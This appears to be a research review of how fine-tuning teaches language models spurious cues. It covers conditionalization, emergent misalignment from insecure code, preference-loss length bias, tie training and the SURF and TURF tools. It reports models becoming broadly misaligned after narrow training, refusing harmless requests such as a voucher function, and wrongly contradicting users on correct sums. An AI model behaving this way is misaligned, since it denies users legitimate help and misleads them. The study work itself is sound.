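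Researchers used seven training setups to study the opposite outcome, in which a model learns a behaviour but shows it mainly when the prompt contains something that was constant in training. They call this conditionalization. The constant feature can be a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), a repeated phrase or the markers that separate messages.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on about 10,000 answers that were both in French and playful. When every training prompt included an identically worded request for a playful response, the model showed neither trait strongly on prompts without that request. Its French had also come to depend on the request, although the request didn't mention French. When the researchers worded the request in thousands of different ways instead, most of the French returned, but playfulness rose only slightly.

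Adding a constant phrase of size $p$ to the two-weight model has a similar effect. The share of the behaviour that appears on prompts with neither the phrase nor the training task becomes

$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2+p^2}.$$

With $a=2$, a phrase of size 2 lowers this share from 80% to 44%. If the developer uses ten unrelated phrases, each in a tenth of the examples, $p^2/10$ replaces $p^2$ and the share rises back to 74%, because each phrase appears too rarely for the behaviour to depend much on it.

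Experiments on emergent misalignment can mislead when a model's misalignment depends on the system prompt used in training. In one setup, researchers trained models on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker and calls it a helpful assistant. Misalignment was significantly lower when they tested the models with a prompt that only called them a helpful assistant than when they tested them with the training prompt. Training with one irrelevant system prompt also reduced misalignment on the test. A researcher who saw only the test results might conclude that the added text had prevented misalignment, when the model had partly learned to make its misalignment depend on that text.

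The same problem affects tests of inoculation prompting, a remedy that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. The experimenters think inoculation prompting also has a real effect, but they couldn't determine how much of the benefit came from conditionalization. The pattern didn't hold in a setup that taught models to answer in Spanish and in capitals, where irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

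### How robust the broad effects are

GPT-4o's 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. They wrote 240 new test prompts and fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

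Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both runs. Three others met it in one run. GPT-4o was also retrained and again showed the effect.

Smaller models can also become misaligned after training on narrow data. Soligo and colleagues found emergent misalignment in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets that included bad medical advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Insecure code may be less effective at causing it in small models. Code is also less like ordinary conversation than medical advice is, so the behaviour has to generalise further to appear there.

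Studies also disagree about when misalignment appears during training. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. Their test could have missed a small effect earlier in training. Betley and colleagues also saw the coding skill appear first in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it kept improving as misalignment grew, so they doubted that stopping early would produce the skill without the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues usually found that misalignment rose steadily as the training error fell.

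The same data can have opposite effects on closely related models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one insecure-code dataset. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed several times over the course of pretraining. A model's size and final test scores may therefore not be enough to predict how fine-tuning will affect it.

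Superficial differences between datasets can also mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that a small amount of benign data reverses the effect, so answer length would be worth checking there too.

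How answers are scored adds more uncertainty. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B appeared emergently misaligned under the usual method after training on several ordinary, benign datasets. When the investigators read the answers, they found that the method had counted several kinds of response that didn't show behaviour spreading from the training data. Comparing each model with one trained on matched harmless data, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, removes some of this error.

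### Whether narrow experiments represent ordinary training

Some researchers doubt that experiments of this kind reveal much about how companies train their main models. A developer's full training mix covers many tasks, so training on it penalises odd behaviour that training only on bird names or insecure code would not. Narrow training can also make its subject unnaturally prominent in a model. Models fine-tuned on documents about a false fact sometimes mentioned it in conversations only loosely related to it, and an informal analysis could detect the fact in their activations before anyone had asked about it. Models trained on a mix of these documents and general text still accepted the false fact, but it seemed less prominent.

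The narrow experiments are still worth taking seriously. Customers of AI companies do deploy models they have fine-tuned on narrow datasets. Even the later training of leading models is much narrower than pretraining, so it could cause milder versions of the same problems. A result from narrow data can also apply to ordinary training if researchers understand its cause well enough to predict when it should occur.

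A direct test is to mix the narrow examples with broader data and see whether the behaviour still spreads. Mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. This suggests that behaviour sometimes spreads even when the data is broader, although that mix was still far less varied than the data used to train a general-purpose assistant.

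## How the training target and loss change which cues are learned

The same answers can produce different habits depending on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In SFT, the loss for a prompt $x$ and a good answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Every token has its own term, whether or not it makes the answer correct. Suppose 90% of the training answers contain a year at a certain point, and nothing in the text so far indicates which ones. The loss is then lowest when the model writes a year there 90% of the time. It makes no difference how many wrong answers also contain a year, because SFT doesn't use wrong answers.

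DPO uses a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

Here, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets, such as 0.1. The margin $m$ starts at 0 and grows as training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Changing both probabilities by the same factor leaves $m$ unchanged.

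KTO trains on single answers. Let $r$ be the log of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an answer, and let $z$ be a reference level that reflects how far the model has moved overall from its starting point. The loss is $1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))$ for a good answer and $1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))$ for a bad one, each multiplied by a weight for that kind of answer.

### One pair of answers under three losses

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, the chosen answer is "Shelley, 1818" and the rejected answer is "Byron". For simplicity, assume the model outputs "Shelley" with probability 0.6 and "Byron" with probability 0.4, then independently adds the year with probability 0.2.

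The SFT loss is $-\log 0.6-\log 0.2\approx 2.12$. It pushes the model toward each choice in the training answer with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gives that choice. This strength is 0.4 for the name and 0.8 for the year, so the unnecessary year gets twice as strong a push as the correct name.

The DPO loss starts at $\log 2\approx 0.69$. In this small model, the margin is $\beta$ times the sum of the changes in the log-odds of naming Shelley and the log-odds of adding a year. The same increase in either one reduces the loss equally, so DPO reinforces adding a year as strongly as naming Shelley.

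The table shows the first push on the name and the year for several kinds of data. A positive number means a push towards naming Shelley or adding the year. Each method also multiplies its pushes by a constant, which the table leaves out.

| Good answer | Bad answer | SFT: name, year | DPO: name, year | KTO: name, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelley, 1818 | Byron | 0.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shelley, 1818 | Byron, 1818 | 0.4, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
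| Shelley | Byron, 1818 | 0.4, −0.2 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Shelley, 1818 | None | 0.4, 0.8 | Not possible | 0.4, 0.8 |

At the start of training, KTO acts like DPO when every good answer has a bad counterpart, and like SFT when there are only good answers. If there were three good answers for every bad one and all of them contained a year, KTO would push the year up by 1.6 and the name up by 1.8, unless the developer gave the bad answers more weight. KTO also doesn't require the good and bad answers to come from the same prompts, so it could reward years in general if most of the good answers were about history and most of the bad ones about arithmetic.

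SFT and DPO also differ in how often the model ends up writing a year. In the 100 pairs from the opening case, 90 have a year only in the chosen answer, and the other ten have no year in either answer. SFT settles at writing a year 90% of the time. Under DPO, no pair penalizes the year, so making it more probable always lowers the loss, and enough training would push its probability towards 100%.

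A cue in the answer can also replace the intended feature under DPO, because all of an answer's tokens contribute to one margin. If the year alone raised the margin, the gradient for the name would shrink, which is another case of gradient starvation. With $\beta=0.1$, however, the log-odds of the year would have to rise by 40 to produce a margin of 4, which is unlikely in a short run. Under SFT, a year written after the name doesn't reduce the gradient for the name. This may be why planted words did so little harm to SFT's accuracy in the experiment by Shuieh and colleagues.

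### Answer length

Length is the best-known real cue in preference training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as features that correlate with people's preferences but don't reflect what the developer wants. *Selective Tie Learning* cites evidence that reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score answers, often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful.

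The DPO loss makes length easy to exploit because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If training makes each token in a detailed writing style just 1% more probable, a 300-token answer in that style gains about 3 in log-probability, while a 100-token answer gains about 1. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin rises by 0.2 at $\beta=0.1$. When the rejected answer is shorter, DPO also makes the model less likely to stop where that answer stopped.

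Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so a preference for length in the data is not always a fault. The question is whether the model favors length more than completeness explains, and whether more preference pairs would correct this.

### Why more preference pairs may not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied that question in a simplified version of DPO. They make four main assumptions:

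- Each answer has a fixed list of features, and training changes only the weight the model gives to each feature.
- Changing a cue while leaving the intended features alone doesn't change which answer people prefer.
- The margins stay small.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others, which rules out perfect ambiguity.

Suppose completeness is the intended feature and length is the cue. For each pair, let $d_c$ be the chosen answer's completeness minus the rejected answer's, and let $d_s$ be the same difference for length, with each scaled to have a mean square of 1. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the means of $d_c$ and $d_s$, and let $\rho$ be the mean of their product. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are the changes in the weights on completeness and length, the margin is $m=\beta(\theta_c d_c+\theta_s d_s)$.

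A pair pulls on the weights with a strength of $1-\sigma(m)$, which is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{m}{4}$ when the margin is small. At the first step, $m=0$, so the weight on length starts to rise if the chosen answers are longer on average. Training stops changing the weights when the average pull in each direction is zero, which requires

$$\theta_c+\rho\,\theta_s=\frac{2\mu_c}{\beta},\qquad \rho\,\theta_c+\theta_s=\frac{2\mu_s}{\beta}.$$

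Solving these for the weight on length gives

$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The table shows the final weights for $\beta=1$, $\mu_c=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

| Average advantage in length, $\mu_s$ | Weight on completeness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.27 | −0.13 |

In the first row, the chosen answers are longer than their completeness explains, and the model learns to favour length. In the last row, the chosen answers have no average advantage in length, but the model learns to avoid length because it is correlated with completeness. Moya and colleagues prove, for any number of features, that if a cue has an average advantage or correlates with an intended feature, its weight is nonzero unless the numbers happen to cancel.

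More pairs from the same source don't change this, because the final weights depend only on averages. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of $\mu_c$, $\mu_s$ and $\rho$ but doesn't change their true values. Moya and colleagues split the error in use into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grows. The other comes from a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, and more data from the same source doesn't reduce it.

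Weight on a cue does harm only if the cue's relation to quality changes. With the weights in the first row, the average margin in training, where better answers are longer, is $0.16\times0.1+0.08\times0.08=0.0224$. If better answers were shorter by the same amount, the margin would fall to $0.016-0.0064=0.0096$.

Suppose, as in the middle row of the table, that people prefer the more complete answer with a probability that follows the curve $\sigma$ and depends only on completeness. DPO assumes this same curve, so with unlimited data it recovers their rule and gives length no weight, however strongly length correlates with completeness. The theorem applies only when the data or the model departs from this case. People might judge partly by length, their choices might follow a different curve, or the model might lack a feature that matters to them and use length as a substitute. All three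 are plausible in real data. In the paper's linear simulations, preferences depended on every feature, including the cues.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network that received the intended features and the cues scrambled together, so it had to learn to separate them. On a test with reversed cues, its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the cues. The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly for such a network, but more data didn't help it either.

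### Training on ties

Developers often discard pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. The developers of Llama 3 did so before DPO, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out. Moya and colleagues propose keeping these ties and choosing the winner of each at random, without changing the DPO loss.

Random winners may seem to add only noise, but they reduce the weight on anything that differs between the two answers. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss for a tie is

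$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right].$$

When either answer in a pair is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, the average logistic loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.81 at 1 and 1.13 at 2, so training pushes the margin towards zero. Suppose the model favours the longer of two equally complete answers by a margin of 2. If the longer answer is labelled as preferred, the pair pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.12. If the shorter one is preferred, the pair pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.88. The downward push is stronger because the model is confidently wrong.

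Both answers are equally complete, so completeness doesn't contribute to the margin, and training on the tie doesn't change its weight. The developer doesn't have to know that length is the problem. If the answers also differ in tone, formatting and flattery, the tie can reduce the weights on these too. But tie training has no direct effect on a cue that is the same in both answers of every tie.

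In the two-feature example, suppose that a quarter of the pairs are ties and the average squared difference in length is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. The weight on length then falls from 0.08 to 0.025, and the weight on completeness rises from 0.16 to 0.19. With several cues, the proof that ties reduce reliance on them requires a further condition, which excludes sets of ties where the cues' correlations with other features strengthen the push towards the cues.

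Counterexamples can also reduce a cue's weight, but the developer must first identify the cue. Too many counterexamples can make the weight negative, so that the model avoids long answers, for example, even when length doesn't matter. A pair labeled as a tie stops changing the weight once the model scores both answers equally.

With 32,000 training pairs, making ties a quarter of the data raised the small network's accuracy on reversed cues from about 25% to about 70%. Ties had little visible effect when there were few pairs.

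Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to recommend one of two invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and number of employees, didn't matter but correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's value in training. The table shows the results of ordinary DPO and of DPO with 30% ties added, where the tied hotels' irrelevant details differed either a little or a lot.

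| Training data | Cues as in training | Cues unrelated to value | Cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the cues | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in the cues | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The model trained on ordinary pairs was right more often than chance on reversed cues, so it had also learned something about price and quality. The models trained with ties received more data, but that alone can't explain the difference between the last two rows. The last model did better with reversed cues than with unrelated ones, which is odd because the two scores should be about the same if it ignored the cues. It may have learned to count the cues slightly against a hotel, or the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

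Tie training depends on the judge being right that two answers are equal. Suppose that the judge accepts one unit of extra length in place of $k$ units of completeness. Pairs the judge calls equal then have $d_c=-k\,d_s$, and the margin is zero only if $\theta_s=k\,\theta_c$. Training on these ties would teach the model the judge's bias towards length. The discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, similarly concludes that ties chosen by a careful but imperfect judge can reduce reliance on features that mislead a hasty judge, but can't take the model beyond the careful judge's standard.

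### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already rates its two answers equally, so some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, compares two ways to choose ties after an initial round of DPO. One estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the cues, which requires computing how the tie would change the model's weights. The other picks the ties whose answers the model rates most differently, which requires only running the model on each tie.

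The simpler rule worked about as well or better. On a version of the hotel task with reversed cues, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Even 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones.

For the second task, the experimenters added emojis to real pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model scored 68.4% with 500 chosen ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones, so it still relied considerably on the emojis.

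The experimenters made each tie by changing only the cues in a preferred answer, for instance by removing its emojis, so they knew which cues differed and could be fairly sure that the two answers were equally good. When people judge which answers are tied, a large margin might mean that one answer is better and the judges missed it. Choosing the ties with the largest margins would then favour these mistakes.

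### Cues inside written reasoning

Training on written reasoning changes the target rather than the loss, because the model must predict every step as well as the final answer. Worked reasoning helped Lin and colleagues' models with unfamiliar card values. But the model predicts each step partly from the earlier ones, so the reasoning can contain shortcut cues of its own.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted cues of this kind in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained a transformer with about 11 million parameters, without pretraining, to work out nested expressions step by step and give the last digit of each result. In one construction, the model computes a value $z$, squares it twice and adds another number. In training, the added number always brings the result back to $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring gives 9, squaring again gives 1 (the last digit of 81), and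 adding 2 gives 3. The model can therefore get the final answer by copying $z$ from an earlier step. In the test, the added number might be 5, so the right answer is 6 but copying gives 3.

Yang and colleagues also trained a recursive model on the same problems. It solves each part in a separate context and returns only the result, so the planted cue isn't visible when the model gives its final answer. The table compares the two models on 300 test problems for each cue.

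| Cue that matched the answer in training | Full working: ordinary test | Full working: cue no longer matches | Full working: answers that follow the cue | Recursive: cue no longer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value computed early in the working | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate value in a discarded calculation | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
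| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

In the first construction, when the cue no longer matched, nearly every answer was either correct or a copy of $z$, so the errors came from the shortcut rather than from poor arithmetic. In the last construction, the model had learned to use a property of the text unrelated to arithmetic.

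Yang and colleagues also proved that a model's answers can depend on the surrounding text. If the rule it learns from the full working has a shorter description than any rule that fits the data using only the current part of the problem, the model will answer at least one part of some training problem correctly within the full working but incorrectly when given that part alone.

The gap was also large on longer problems, but this is weaker evidence of shortcuts. When the working was 25% to 50% longer than the longest in training, accuracy fell to 24.5% with the full working but stayed at 99.3% in the recursive model. The model learned a separate set of numbers to represent each position in the text and was not trained on positions beyond the training length, which could cause many of the errors even without a shortcut cue.

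These models were tiny, and every planted cue was perfectly predictive in training. A large pretrained model might already be able to do the arithmetic and copy less often. Still, the experiment shows that including correct working in every training example is not enough to prevent a shortcut.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to prevent shortcuts by changing how much each example contributes to training. Their method, published in March, uses a small validation set that follows the true rule. It compares the gradient of each training example, which determines how that example would change the model's weights, with the average gradient of the validation set. It also measures the share $R$ of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning. If $A$ is the similarity between the two gradients, on a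 scale from −1 to 1, the example gets the score and weight

$$S=\max(0,\,0.3-A)+\max(0,\,R-0.5),\qquad w=e^{-3S}.$$

An example with $A=-0.1$ and $R=0.8$ has a score of 0.7 and counts only about 12% as much as an example with a score of 0. A second step, which Cao and colleagues call gradient surgery, alters the gradients. It halves the contribution of the answer tokens when $R$ is above 0.5. When $A$ is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if that part points against the validation gradient, but when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, it removes a useful part.

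The tests of the method used three artificial tasks and a model of 3.2 million parameters. One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut rule in 70% of examples and the true rule in 30%. On test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the method averaged 87.9% accuracy over the three tasks, compared with 19.4% for SFT, 40.1% for reweighting alone and 40.5% for gradient surgery alone. Training with the method took about 2.5 times as long as SFT.

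The method had an important advantage over SFT because it used 500 validation examples that followed the true rule. Adding these to the 2,000 training examples would be an obvious comparison, but Cao and colleagues don't include it among the eleven they report. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting shortcuts. If the shortcut rule determined the labels in 70% of the data, some labels are wrong. For instance, 6 and 1 would be labelled as adding up to at least 10. The method may then work partly by finding mislabelled examples, which is easier than finding correctly labelled examples that support a shortcut.

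## Unintended cues in the training data of chat assistants

The training data of a chat assistant contains cues that its developer did not intend. After pretraining, the developer combines many datasets, each meant to produce one behaviour, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues studied what happens when each dataset also has its own vocabulary, format or type of question. The assistant can then learn to choose a behaviour based on the prompt's style instead of the user's needs.

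### How separate datasets create cues

A dataset with a uniform style looks narrow on its own. If every request in a coding dataset is formal, no example shows whether formality matters. Once the developer adds datasets of casual requests for other things, the combined data is ambiguous, because formality varies and becomes a cue for code.

This is easy to examine in Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1, because Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data. The SFT mixture has about 940,000 examples, and 6.8% of them come from numinamath, a mathematics dataset. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of numinamath's prompts but in 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. Even if everything else in the mixture were mathematics, numinamath would supply about 96% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX. Any pattern peculiar to numinamath's answers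 is therefore correlated with LaTeX in the prompt.

Training on a mixture of datasets also favours the use of such cues. A model that replied to everything with code would have a higher error on the other datasets, so it does better by writing code only after prompts that resemble the coding data, which it can recognise partly by their style.

Murray and colleagues contrast the training of chat assistants with the tasks in earlier research on shortcuts, where the right feature is usually well defined. For example, whether one sentence follows from another has a definite answer. A set of refusals shows that the assistant should sometimes refuse, but rarely shows exactly which requests it should refuse.

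### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such failures. It needs access only to a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and data are secret. The user describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting people who are right. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian". A language model extracted the attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.

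Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Send each prompt to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. A score above 70 indicates a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
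5. Give each attribute a new weight for the next draw.

The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it:

$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Suppose that two kept prompts ask for a yes or no and score 90 and 80, while a third is about cars and scores 40. "Asks for a yes or no" then has a weight of 170 and "about cars" a weight of 40, so the next round draws the first attribute about four times as often.

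A search typically runs for up to 20 rounds. Different searches converge on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel and took the best prompts from all of them.

### What the search found in commercial models

The table shows the percentage of the search's 75 final prompts on which each model failed. The models date from late 2025, except Tülu 3, which is older.

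| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
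| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. With the typical settings, 15 searches of 20 rounds try 108,000 prompts, and the table covers only 75 of the worst. A model that wrongly refused one prompt in 1,000 would refuse about 108 of them, enough to fill all 75 places and score 100%. Low percentages are also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed failures. Its attributes came from Tülu 3's prompts, so it might never try a format that acts as a cue only in another company's data.

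Murray and colleagues also checked whether the failures were one-offs. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. The models generally failed tens of percent of the time, except in the mathematics search, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable, but the test doesn't measure how often people write such prompts. Adding the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made failures much rarer.

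Some of the prompts were ordinary. GPT-5.1 answered a list of plans for different weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") with a Python program. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine web function whose name included *voucher* and warned of illegal access to financial data.

Haiku 4.5 told users that correct sums were wrong, then gave the same sum as the correction. It did this in all 20 attempts at "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or when the numbers were written as words. It rejected most small sums, but accepted many in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. The model can evidently add, so most likely something in the form of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user. Confirming this would require the training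 data.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

The training data for Tülu 3 is available, and Murray and colleagues searched it with a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" are grouped together.

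Given a prompt and a bad answer, the tracing works as follows:

1. A language model describes the answer in ten phrases, without knowing what was wrong with it.
2. A second language model, which does know, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these phrases, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data.
4. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the same training examples.
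5. It matches the descriptions of the failing prompt to the clusters. The description whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The first model isn't given the complaint because it would tend to repeat it in phrases like "didn't follow instructions", which would be useless for finding similar answers. In one case, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code, and the model gave a long answer full of code. Of the 1,000 matches, "mentions a programming concept" applied to 847, "mentions Python" to 312 and "is in Korean" to 3.

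The count is limited evidence because it has no baseline. A description that fits 80% of all training prompts would get about 800 hits whatever the bad answer was. TURF therefore identifies a possible cause, which one has to test by other means, such as changing the prompts or retraining the model.

### Ambiguity in the Tülu 3 mixture

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered language questions with code when the wording was formal. TURF linked the code to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. A word count supports this link, since *elucidate* occurs about 2,000 times in the training data and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset, codealpaca. This is feature ambiguity, because formal wording and requests for code occur together. The other 15% may include counterexamples, but evidently too few to break the link.

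LaTeX is a more harmful cue. In the numinamath dataset, 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to make up the library's output. To test whether LaTeX triggers this behavior, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing the problems. The model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after the final stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Answers that rely on a missing tool are bad training examples in any notation, but the LaTeX cue affects how often the model copies them.

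A third style cue shortened the model's reasoning. Tülu 3's data includes tasks that ask the model to extract a fact from a text. Their prompts use phrases such as "You will be shown" and the heading "Context:", and they ask for a brief answer such as "YES". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for brief answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word instead of working through the problem, and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed, which suggests that the new style did not make the questions themselves harder. This comparison makes the result more convincing than the word count for *elucidate*.

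Such cues can also distort benchmark results. If a logic test happens to use the format of the extraction tasks, Tülu 3 will appear worse at logic than it is.

### Narrowness in the Tülu 3 mixture

Other faults come from small groups of examples that are all alike in some important way. Tülu 3's data includes coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model question false assumptions. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the answer corrects the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

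This group of questions is distributionally narrow. The answer should depend on whether the claim is true, but every claim in the group is false. A model that rejects every question of this form would therefore fit the examples just as well as one that checks the claim.

The data on the model's identity has the same gap. Tülu 3 learns what it is and that Ai2 made it from just 220 prompts. These include no examples of what to say about other models, and Tülu 3 sometimes credits those to Ai2 as well. TURF matched the error to questions about the creator of an AI model, with 212 hits, which is a low count but close to the total number of identity prompts. Even a fault in about 0.02% of the mixture can therefore show up in use, presumably because little else in the data concerns who made a model.

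A handful of training examples had a similar effect on questions about the iPhone 13. In these examples, the assistant declines to give technical details of the phone, apparently because they are confidential. After training, Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the phone. Murray and colleagues found the cause by searching the data for the product's name. A keyword search works when the trigger is a rare name, but it would not have identified formal vocabulary as a trigger unless someone had already guessed which words to look for.

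Some odd habits come from training answers that are themselves wrong, rather than from a cue or a gap in the data. For example, some training examples answer simple questions with fiction. In one, a parent wants to encourage a child to read, and the response is a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 wrote in this literary style about 8% of the time on simple prompts like these. Many answers in the "no answer" dataset of Shuieh and colleagues were also wrong.

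### Retraining with different examples

The strongest evidence that the data caused one of these faults comes from retraining. Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of false invention claims paired with corrections and true claims paired with proper answers. Models rejected true claims less often when the training data had fewer corrections or more true claims. They still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case, so the improvement did not come from a general loss of scepticism.

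Removing all of coconot also lowered the rate at which models rejected true claims, regardless of the number of invention questions. The other 11,000 or so prompts had apparently made the models more likely to contradict users in general, and the invention questions added to that. Someone inspecting each group of examples separately could miss such a combined effect.

These retraining experiments did not include the later stages of Tülu 3's training. Murray and colleagues studied those stages separately by comparing the published versions of the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Habits learned in SFT, such as giving short answers in Malay, strengthened in some cases and weakened in others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen. The habits generally did not disappear.

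The model made the invention error less often when the prompt included any earlier exchanges, even ones in which the assistant wrongly rejected a claim. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the habit for short standalone questions, and that added context makes a prompt less like the training examples. A test that uses only single questions may therefore overstate how often such a habit appears in long conversations.

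### Sentence structure as a signal for subject area

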